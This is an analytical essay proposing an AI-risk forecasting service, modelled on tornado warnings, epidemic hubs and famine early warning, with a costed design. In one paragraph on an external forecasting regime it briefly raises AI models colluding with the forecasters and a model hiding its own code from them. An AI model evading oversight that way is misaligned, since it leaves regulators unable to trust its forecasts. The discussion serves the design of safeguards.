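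The service has partly traded false alarms for missed tornadoes. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, during a spring of deadly outbreaks, the service tried to reduce false alarms. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) found that detection, lead time and false alarms all fell in 2012. The paper distinguishes the quality of a warning system from its threshold for issuing a warning. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms and more missed tornadoes, without making forecasters any better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones.

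A fall in both false alarms and missed events would be a better measure of skill, and it usually takes new information or a more exact target. In October 2007 the National Weather Service stopped warning whole counties and began warning only the area in a storm's path. Claims Journal (2017) reports that the false alarm ratio was about 76% in the decade before a tornado destroyed Greensburg, Kansas, in May 2007, and about 73% in the decade after. Some of that drop must have come from the higher warning threshold after 2011, so it is hard to say how much the smaller warning areas contributed.

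Averages over all tornadoes also hide how well the service does on the worst ones. Bewley and colleagues found that the average lead time for tornadoes rated EF3 or above, which do severe damage and make up about 3% of the total, has met the goal since 2008. An AI service should likewise report its detection rate and lead time separately for each level of severity.

It should also define lead time carefully. The weather service divides each tornado's track into one-minute segments and averages the lead time over them, so a late warning can still have a positive lead time. In December 2022 it issued a warning for a tornado near Dallas seven minutes after touchdown. Anyone in the first seven minutes of the tornado's path had no warning, but the official lead time was 2.65 minutes. Since 2017 this method has added 0.85 minutes, or 12%, to the average. The average lead time at touchdown is therefore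 about seven minutes, and the official average is about eight.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

The evidence on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, estimated that US tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people in areas where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,200 residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter. Respondents believed the warnings were more accurate than they were.

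Deaths are better evidence than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure. Bewley and colleagues found that the weather service has no data on how the public responds to its warnings, so it cannot settle the question. False alarms probably do some harm, but clearly not enough to make people ignore warnings that are wrong 70% of the time.

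AI warnings of severe harm would be wrong far more often than tornado warnings. If a regulator acted whenever a well-calibrated forecast reached 2%, 49 of every 50 actions at that threshold would be false alarms. Sheltering from a tornado takes half an hour, while pausing a model's training for three months could cost billions. After a few such pauses, companies and politicians would press the service to raise its threshold, much as the public did after 2011.

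A disaster without a warning creates the opposite pressure. *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (Gerard, 2026) describes complaints in October 2026 about a New Mexico storm that had no warning even though its tornado debris showed clearly on radar. An AI service should therefore fix its thresholds in advance, publish the costs and losses behind them, and review them on a schedule rather than after each failure.

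### What could serve as a warning for AI

AI companies already use something like a tornado warning. Under their safety frameworks, they list dangerous capabilities, test their models for them, and add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's danger ratings, which the AI Digest survey asked about, are part of such a framework. Like radar, these tests can only detect a danger that already exists. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, objects that the tested capabilities may be poor proxies for danger, and that a model may already be dangerous in a way nobody measured.

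The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. A forecasting service could score these estimates if it had access to them. But each company defines its own tiers and judges when a model has reached one, so it could make its own estimate come true.

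The wording of RAND's reassessment triggers strongly affects when they are reached. One trigger concerns multiweek software projects. The best model's 50% horizon on METR's new tasks is about a week, so at the latest growth rate it would reach two weeks in under four months. By Naam's figures for ordinary work inside OpenAI, the trigger is years away. The other trigger is the automation of more than half of AI research, and only the AI companies can see whether that has happened. Sarma and colleagues note that the evidence so far comes largely from researchers at those companies, who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution.

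Abaluck, an economist, wants regulators to act on a forecast instead of waiting for a demonstrated capability. An outside body would build forecasting systems from several companies' AI models and give those systems read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would forecast the probability of specific disasters one, three, six and 12 months ahead, assuming the developer keeps to its current plans. If the probability passed a threshold, the developer would have to pause. It could resume after a human audit, once the forecast had stayed low for a fixed period.

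These forecasts are worded as precisely as a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI publicly releases a future model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The forecast is the probability that, by June 2029, an incident kills at least a million people worldwide and access to the model contributed substantially to it. The systems would also forecast more common events, such as release dates and minor security incidents, and would first have to match human forecasters on those.

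Weather forecasters are making a similar move with Warn-on-Forecast, an experimental set of models that lets them alert people before a tornado appears on radar. NSSL's *2025 In a Flash* (2025), from the US laboratory for severe storms, reports that in March 2025 forecasters used it to alert emergency workers in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado. That was one success, chosen by the laboratory that built the system. The forecasters could also test the system on many storms a year, whereas Abaluck's would have no disasters to learn from.

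Abaluck leaves the threshold open, saying only that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. The cost-loss rule gives a much lower threshold for a disaster that kills a million people. AIRO's exchange rate between deaths and money equates that many deaths with about $2.2 trillion. If a pause cost $50 billion and prevented the disaster, the threshold would be about 2.3%. If the regulator valued each life at $10 million, the threshold would be 0.5%. It would be higher if the pause only delayed the disaster, because the pause would prevent less of the loss.

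Developers might respond by taking more care, as intended, or by hiding information. Abaluck proposes audits and criminal penalties for hiding it, and would keep secret which AI models do the forecasting so that developers and their models cannot collude with them. It is harder to deal with a model that hides its own code from the forecasters, and Abaluck thinks this probably cannot be entirely prevented.

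### Whether warnings would come early enough

Eight minutes is enough for a tornado warning because most people are only a short walk from some shelter. Responses to AI risk take much longer, and each needs a different kind of notice:

| Weather notice | Its lead time | AI counterpart | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | Up to three days | Range of likely capabilities in one to two years | Lawmakers, planners |
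| Watch | Two hours or more | A dangerous skill is likely within six to 12 months | AI companies, regulators |
| Warning | About eight minutes | AI agents are exploiting a named software flaw now | Security teams |

Security teams can act within hours once they know about a danger. In the Hugging Face case, a warning based on the first public disclosure would have been five days late. To help other companies, someone would have had to warn them based on the first signs inside OpenAI's tests.

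AI companies could use six to 12 months' notice to prepare safeguards before a skill appears. Forecasts at that range are informative, since they have predicted test scores more accurately than assuming no change. But they have rarely beaten the best trend line, which companies could also act on.

Lawmakers are the least likely to have enough time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the main rules for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold in three, and no forecaster has shown skill over such a range.

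Triggers partly solve this problem. Lawmakers can argue about a rule years in advance and write it to take effect when an agreed measure passes an agreed level, so only the measurement and the response have to be fast. Triggers work best for dangers people have already imagined.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A rain forecast changes how many people carry umbrellas but not whether it rains. Forecasts about epidemics and AI development can change the outcome, because it depends on people who read them.

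A forecast can make itself less likely to come true. People who hear that an epidemic will be severe stay at home, and it becomes less severe. In the spring of 2020, Americans did much of this without orders. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used mobile-phone records to count visits to businesses. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions accounted for only seven of them. People responded strongly to the number of deaths reported in their own county. This shows that they react to news of danger, but not how much forecasts in particular influenced them.

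A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular pace, became a plan for the whole industry. The industry's official roadmaps used it as their baseline, and chipmakers believed they would fall behind if they did not match that pace. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

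AI forecasts could help bring about what they predict or help prevent it. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts of progress attract money and talent, which may speed it up, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. A company might treat METR's time-horizon trend as a schedule to keep. But a forecast that AI agents will break into hospitals could lead hospitals to improve their defences. A service that published both forecasts might therefore make models more capable and hospitals safer, and it could not assume that the two effects would cancel out.

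### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical framework in which the forecast changes the probabilities of the outcomes, and forecasters repeatedly correct their method using the latest results.

Suppose a serious AI incident has a 30% chance next quarter if the service forecasts 0%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast p prompts companies to take precautions that cut the chance by half a point:

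actual chance = 0.30 − 0.5 × p

If the service forecasts 30%, the actual chance falls to 15%. If it corrects its next forecast to 15%, companies relax and the chance rises to 22.5%. Further corrections move it to 18.75%, then 20.6%, and eventually 20%. A forecast of 20% is still accurate after everyone has reacted to it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable*.

They prove that repeated correction converges on a stable forecast if outcomes do not respond too strongly. Here, the actual chance must change by less than one point for each point in the forecast. Suppose companies react three times as strongly, so that the chance is 0.50 − 1.5 × p, or zero where that would be negative. A forecast of 20% would still be accurate. But a service that started at 30% would correct to 5%, then 42.5%, then 0% and 50%, and would alternate between the last two for ever. (In practice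 it would have many quarters of data and could average them, but it would also have to notice that its own forecasts were causing the swings.)

Reflexivity also undermines proper scores. In the first example, the stable forecast of 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16. If the service says 27.5%, frightened companies bring the chance down to about 16%, and the expected score improves to 0.149. Exaggerating improves the score because it makes the outcome easier to predict. It also makes the incident less likely, so the service could easily convince itself that exaggerating was right. But it would no longer be calibrated, and users who noticed would start to take its warnings less seriously.

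A hub could reduce this temptation by publishing only the ensemble forecast and keeping individual forecasts sealed until the question resolves. One forecaster among 30 usually has little effect on the median, so misreporting their own forecast would do little to change the outcome.

### Why a good warning can look wrong

Suppose a service gives a 60% chance that AI agents will use a newly found flaw to break into at least one hospital this month. Hospitals fix the flaw and none are broken into. The service's Brier score on the question is 0.36, while a sceptic who said 0% gets a perfect score of 0.

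Surveyors can check a tornado warning afterwards because the tornado leaves the same track whether or not people take shelter. Showing that the warning saved lives is harder. When Bewley and colleagues recommended that the weather service measure its performance by deaths, its parent agency replied that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, so the numbers would be too small to mean much.

An AI service could copy tornado forecasters by forecasting the danger separately from the harm. For instance, it could forecast how many times attackers will try to exploit the flaw. Hospitals' defences affect that number less than they affect the number of successful break-ins. The service could also compare hospitals that fixed the flaw with those that didn't. If attackers got into ten of the 50 hospitals that left it unfixed and one of the 200 that fixed it, the warning was justified and the fix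 probably worked. The comparison is imperfect, since hospitals that respond quickly to warnings are likely to be better defended anyway.

### Projections under stated assumptions

When people's reactions to a forecast could change the outcome, forecasters usually make a separate forecast for each of several possible reactions. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has done this since December 2020. In a typical round, the organisers combined two uncertainties, such as fast or slow vaccination and a more or less transmissible variant, into four scenarios. Several teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under each scenario.

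Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, first compared each scenario's assumptions with what had happened to vaccination and variants, then assessed the hub's projections for the periods when the assumptions were close to reality. This separated errors caused by bad models from errors caused by assumptions that had not come true. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until a variant that nobody had planned for arrived. While the assumptions held, an ensemble that averaged the teams' probabilities was more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained the outcomes about as often as they should.

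An AI service could check its projections the same way. It might build four scenarios by combining two growth rates for time horizons with two policy options, such as governments requiring or not requiring outside testing before release. After six months, it would see which scenario was closest to what had happened and score only the projections for that one. It should expect its assumptions to become outdated quickly, since a new training method could invalidate them as a new variant did.

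This method can't show whether the projected effect of a policy was right, because that effect is the difference between two scenarios and at most one of them happens. Epidemiologists can learn something by comparing states that took different measures, but similar comparisons between leading AI companies are harder because there are only a few, and they sell to the same customers and hire from one another.

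Scenarios can be useful even if nobody scores them. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios for testing policies. An official can ask whether a proposed rule would still work in all five without knowing how likely each is. But to know when to act, the official also needs either a probability or a trigger.

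The AI Futures Project made a projection of this kind for an actual decision. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. The forecasters' median estimate was that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. One plausible reason for the small effect is that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime.

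If the delay's only benefit were extra time, it would look like a poor precaution under the cost-loss rule. But Amodei's stated reason was to improve security and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and the estimate does not measure how much safer the model will be as a result. Nobody will observe the world in which Anthropic trained the model on time, so the estimate of two to three days cannot be scored. A service could still score the component forecasts behind the estimate, such as how fast Anthropic's research is going, and give the estimate more or less weight accordingly.

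## Who would run the service, with what data and money

The fifth premise is that some organization with access to the data, independence from the companies it forecasts, and steady funding can keep the service going. Weather, epidemic and famine forecasters all depend on such organizations, and since 2025 the US government has strained three of its own by cutting their staff or funding.

### Four services and who pays for them

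| Service | Who pays | Size | Since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 23 member states, under a treaty | 578 staff | Gained about 50 staff |
| US National Weather Service | US government, under a law dating from 1890 | About 4,000 staff and over $1 billion a year before the cuts | Lost about 15% of its staff |
| CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics | US government, by yearly appropriation | Shares a $30 million budget line | The line fell from $55 million |
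| FEWS NET, which forecasts famine | US government, through contractors | Budget undisclosed | Stopped for six months, then resumed |

According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the centre's founding Convention came into force in 1975, and a Council of its member states governs it. A technical committee reviews the accuracy of its forecasts every year, and the Turkish Court of Accounts audited its 2025 books. If one government stopped paying, 22 others would still fund the centre. But a service founded by treaty takes time to set up. ECMWF issued its first operational forecasts in 1979, four years after the Convention came into force, and AI companies replace their models many times in four years.

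FEWS NET, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, is in some ways the closest parallel to an AI risk service, because it forecasts harm that its own government may have helped to cause. Its analysts combine crop reports, market prices and satellite images to predict hunger up to nine months ahead. According to Devex, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) set it up 40 years ago and paid contractors such as Chemonics to run it. When the Trump administration froze foreign aid in early 2025, the system stopped for six months. It now belongs to the State Department, which did not answer questions from NPR (2025) about the system's budget.

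In August 2026 FEWS NET left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, where the administration had already cut aid, out of a regular outlook on food needs. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) quotes Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official, who thought the government did not want its own system to record the damage. The State Department replied that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and after protests it said that reporting on the three countries would resume in September. Konyndyk's account of the motive is unproven, but because policy priorities help decide coverage by the department's own account, a reader can't tell whether a country was left out because hunger there has eased. A government that wanted its AI industry to grow would have a similar reason to drop an awkward AI forecasting target.

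### Missing balloons

Weather offices normally launch balloons twice a day from about 100 sites to measure the air above them. In March 2025, as staff left, the National Weather Service cut or ended launches at eight of these sites (ABC News' *Experts say US weather forecasts will worsen as DOGE cuts balloon launches*). Gerard (2026) reports in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites* that by October 2026 the gaps had spread, and much of the central and western United States was missing the morning flight that international standards require. Gerard blames broken facilities as well as staff shortages.

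On 13 April 2026, five tornadoes struck near Kansas City. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) reports that the local office's forecast that afternoon had given no chance of tornadoes. In a July letter to the agency (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026), House Democrats wrote that nobody had launched a weather balloon upstream of eastern Kansas beforehand, and that the tornado watch came 30 minutes before the first touchdown. The agency aims to issue watches two hours ahead.

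The agency has responded to such criticism by saying that there is no evidence its models have degraded. One bad forecast can't refute that, since the weather service missed tornadoes long before 2025. The 2025 hurricane season was also a weak test because no hurricane made landfall in the United States (UGA Extension). Meteorologists could settle the matter by rerunning forecasts for days when every balloon flew, leaving out data from the balloons that were missing in 2026. ECMWF tests the value of its data this way. The House Democrats asked whether the agency had made any such assessment.

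In November 2026 the National Weather Service told its offices to resume launching weather balloons every 12 hours, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches*. Launches had become less frequent even though the law still made the government responsible for weather forecasts, and forecasts came out every day. An AI service under pressure could likewise keep publishing on time while testing fewer and fewer models, so it should print beside every forecast how many models it tested and how many it meant to test.

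### What became of Rivers and George's proposal

In summer 2020 the epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers and her co-author Dylan George argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States was relying on "an arbitrary assortment of academics" to forecast the pandemic, and that nobody would handle a hurricane that way. They wanted a national centre for forecasting infectious disease, like the National Weather Service (Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health, *Cloudy With a Chance of Covid*). On its first full day in office, in January 2021, the Biden administration announced that it would create one (Political Science Quarterly, 2021). According to Undark's *The Elusive Goal of Nationwide Disease Prediction* (2025), CDC made Rivers the centre's first associate director, George later became its director, and in 2023 the centre set up Insight Net, a network of 13 research groups with up to $262 million in funding,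 to work with state and local health departments.

The centre has been modestly useful. During a measles outbreak at a Chicago shelter in 2024, its model, after a couple of weeks of updates, predicted 57 to 65 cases, and there were 57. The forecast came too late to change the response, but it helped the city plan staffing and tell hospitals how long the outbreak would last. Forecasting for the public was harder to sustain. A Boston television station added disease charts to its weather reports, then skipped several weeks when infections were too low to report. An AI risk forecasting service would have to keep publishing through such weeks, even without an audience.

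Funding has been less steady than demand. CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan* cuts the line that the centre shares with a data platform from $55 million to $30 million. ASPPH, an association of schools of public health, has asked Congress for $50 million for the centre alone. CDC cannot spend the $30 million on something else, because Congress made the amounts in the agency's budget tables legally binding for 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview*, 2026). For 2027 the administration proposes to fold the line into a $280 million budget for data modernisation (CDC), which would leave the centre with no sum of its own for Congress to protect.

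Rivers and George got their institution within about a year, far faster than Europe got ECMWF. Five years later its budget was smaller, but the centre still exists, and CDC was still publishing influenza forecasts in 2026.

### Who does what for AI now

The non-profits METR and Epoch AI produce the two most usable measures of AI capability. Two government bodies also test models. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science ministry, examines them for dangerous skills such as hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, as is the National Weather Service. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the administration changed its name and purpose, so a forecaster who relied on its tests would have to allow for another such change.

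The Forecasting Research Institute runs an expert panel, a contest for AI forecasters and the weekly AIRO dashboard. Metaculus hosts thousands of forecasting questions on many subjects. Sentinel is a small team that looks for early signs of global catastrophe. Its software scans millions of news items a week, a language model picks out the ones that might matter, and human forecasters assign probabilities to some of them.

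One of Sentinel's weekly briefs from August 2025 shows what this produces. The forecasters had given a 44% chance of a ceasefire in Gaza within a month. They reported that none had come and gave 17% for the next 30 days. They had also raised their probability of a declared famine in Gaza by the end of the year from 18% in March to 41%, and the UN-backed classification declared one later in August. The update improved their Brier score on that question from 0.67 to 0.35. They gave an 8% chance that Meta would have the most capable AI system of any company at the end of the year, but no outsider could settle that question because it counted unreleased systems. The brief ends with an overall status of green, so Sentinel does record quiet weeks.

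Donors pay for nearly all the non-profit work. Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus have all received large grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. If it changed its priorities, all three could lose funding, as FEWS NET did in 2025. Money from AI companies can raise doubts about independence. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built, and Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to test unreleased models.

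A good deal of measurement and forecasting exists, but nobody joins the two. No organisation does for AI test results and AI incidents together what FluSight does for influenza. AIRO comes closest, but nobody can score most of its forecasts, and the incident side is weaker still.

### A private centre, an open hub or a government agency

Linch Zhang, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, designed a forecasting body for this kind of risk in *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (2022). The centre would work like a hedge fund, but turn information into calibrated probabilities instead of prices. It would keep these private by default and share them with trusted people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good using evidence and calculation. Most of its 50 to 1,000 employees would build data pipelines, follow the news, write precise questions and talk to users rather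 than make forecasts.

The forecasters would work in three kinds of team. Cold teams would go through every standing question every three to 12 months. Signal teams would watch for changes, such as unusual pneumonia cases in one city, and say which probabilities those changes affected. Hot teams would then revise those probabilities, usually within 24 hours. If the chance of a disaster passed a preset threshold, the centre would alert a decision-maker such as Open Philanthropy.

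Zhang admits that the case is less clear for AI than for pandemics, because nobody yet knows which warning signs matter. He proposes building up a staff of forecasters while researchers work that out. A reader commenting on the proposal raised the harder objection that it gives few examples of what anyone would do with the extra weeks of warning. Zhang partly anticipates this by suggesting attaching a crisis-response team, since people in the movement took COVID-19 seriously early but then did little about it.

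| | Private centre | Open hub | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Rests on a few donors | Many teams, so no one team controls the result | Rests on ministers and yearly budgets |
| Secrecy | Can use dangerous information | Has to leave it out | Can use classified information |
| Speed | About a day | Weekly or monthly | Minutes, once staff have the authority to warn |
| Trust | Only insiders see the record | Anyone can check the record | Official standing, but open to political suspicion |

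Keeping forecasts private avoids helping attackers, who might benefit from a public forecast that agents will soon exploit a certain kind of flaw. A private forecast is also easier to score, because it has less effect on the event it concerns. But a hospital has no reason to believe a centre whose past forecasts it has never seen. Private forecasts also tempt people to profit from them. Zhang regrets that few people in the movement bet against the relevant shares before the pandemic, and a centre whose readers traded on its forecasts would have a reason never to publish them.

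A private forecaster could still build a public record. On the day of each forecast, it would publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that anyone can recompute from the forecast's text but nobody can turn back into the text. The text would need some random characters added, or a reader could discover the forecast by trying every percentage from 1 to 99. The forecaster would then have to release the text on a date fixed in advance, whether or not the forecast had turned out well. Otherwise, it could release only its successful forecasts.

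Zhang also considered placing the centre inside a national government but judged that the drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits, because the forecasters would lose control over their questions and over what happened next. FEWS NET's record supports this. But only a government can compel a company to hand over data, and a government's warning reaches people who have never heard of effective altruism. An open hub is the best place to start for a service that has yet to show any skill, because it costs little and its failures would be public. A government institute that already handles secrets could do the restricted work.

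### Getting inside the companies

An open hub has no access to unreleased models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

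The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power. Bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't send them away, whereas both AI companies let evaluators in by choice. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not part of either arrangement. Still, evaluators inside two leading companies can see far more than anyone outside could a year earlier.

For forecasting, delays matter about as much as redactions. If the longest time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by nearly 80% during a three-month delay. Forecasters can correct for a constant delay, as epidemiologists do for late hospital reports, but not for one that depends on what the results show. If a company released reassuring results after one month and worrying ones after four, the latest published figures would always look too good.

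A service should therefore ask each company for very little, on fixed terms. Evaluators working inside the company could send the service three figures 30 days after each quarter ends: the best index score of any model the company has, released or not; the hours its agents worked; and the number of times an agent exceeded its permissions. The company would agree beforehand not to redact or delay them. Rounding the hours to the nearest doubling would hide most of what a competitor could use and still give incident forecasts the exposure data they lack. Evaluators who had seen the figures would have to take no part in forecasts that those figures resolve.

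### The smallest service worth running

The smallest useful version is a monthly open hub for AI, with a staff of about 12. It would forecast eight quantities, three, six and 12 months ahead:

| Target | Settled by | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI's figure on the last day of the quarter | A rise of 14 points a year |
| Record 80% time horizon | METR's figure on a named task set | Doubling every seven months, and every 131 days |
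| Best scores on four tests of dangerous skills | Independent runs with fixed tools, attempts and spending | The score that the index implies |
| Break-ins by AI agents that nobody told to attack | The service's investigators, 90 days after the quarter | Average of the last four quarters |
| Attacks by AI agents that disrupt a hospital | The same | The same |

Eight quantities yield only 32 outcomes a year, so collecting the roughly 340 independent outcomes needed to separate two closely matched forecasters would take more than a decade. The service should therefore also ask about 100 yes-or-no questions every quarter. It could ask two about each of the index's 41 benchmarks, on whether the best score will pass a given level, and draw the other 18 or so from incidents. The answers would be related, because a strong new model raises many scores at once. If every two questions are worth one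 independent question, which is a guess, the service would collect the equivalent of 200 independent outcomes a year and could start to tell good forecasters from bad ones within two years.

The service would publish its estimate of current capabilities, the new forecasts and the scores of the old ones on the first Tuesday of every month, even if nothing had changed. Both people and AI systems could submit forecasts, and the headline figure would be the plain median. The service would score yes-or-no questions with Brier and logarithmic scores, and would not accept forecasts of 0% or 100%. It would score forecasts of quantities with the weighted interval score, using a logarithmic scale for the time horizon. It would archive every forecast, the wording of every question and a dated copy of the data as they stood that day. It would not publish probabilities of catastrophe, which AIRO already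 publishes, or round-the-clock warnings, which need many more staff.

These costs are rough:

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12 people at $200,000 each, with overheads | $2.4 million |
| Tests of dangerous skills | 4 tests on 10 models every quarter, at $10,000 a run | $1.6 million |
| Human forecasters | 30 people, 10 hours a month, at $100 an hour | $0.4 million |
| AI forecasters | 5 systems, 400 questions, 12 updates, at $4 each | $0.1 million |
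| Prizes and an outside audit | Fixed sum | $0.3 million |
| Total | | $4.8 million |

Three of the staff would settle questions, three would investigate incidents, and the rest would be two engineers, two statisticians, an editor and a director. The total cost is about a sixth of the budget line that CDC's forecasting centre shares with other programmes. The least certain figure is the price of a test run. If each run cost $50,000, the total would rise to about $11 million.

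The service would cost about $48 million over ten years. It should secure as much of that as it can at the start, from at least four funders who each pay no more than a quarter, so that losing one would cut its income by at most $1.2 million a year. The easiest way to make up that loss would be to drop three quarters of the test runs, because nobody would notice for a while. The service's founding rules should therefore require it to cut the prizes, the paid forecasters and three staff posts first.
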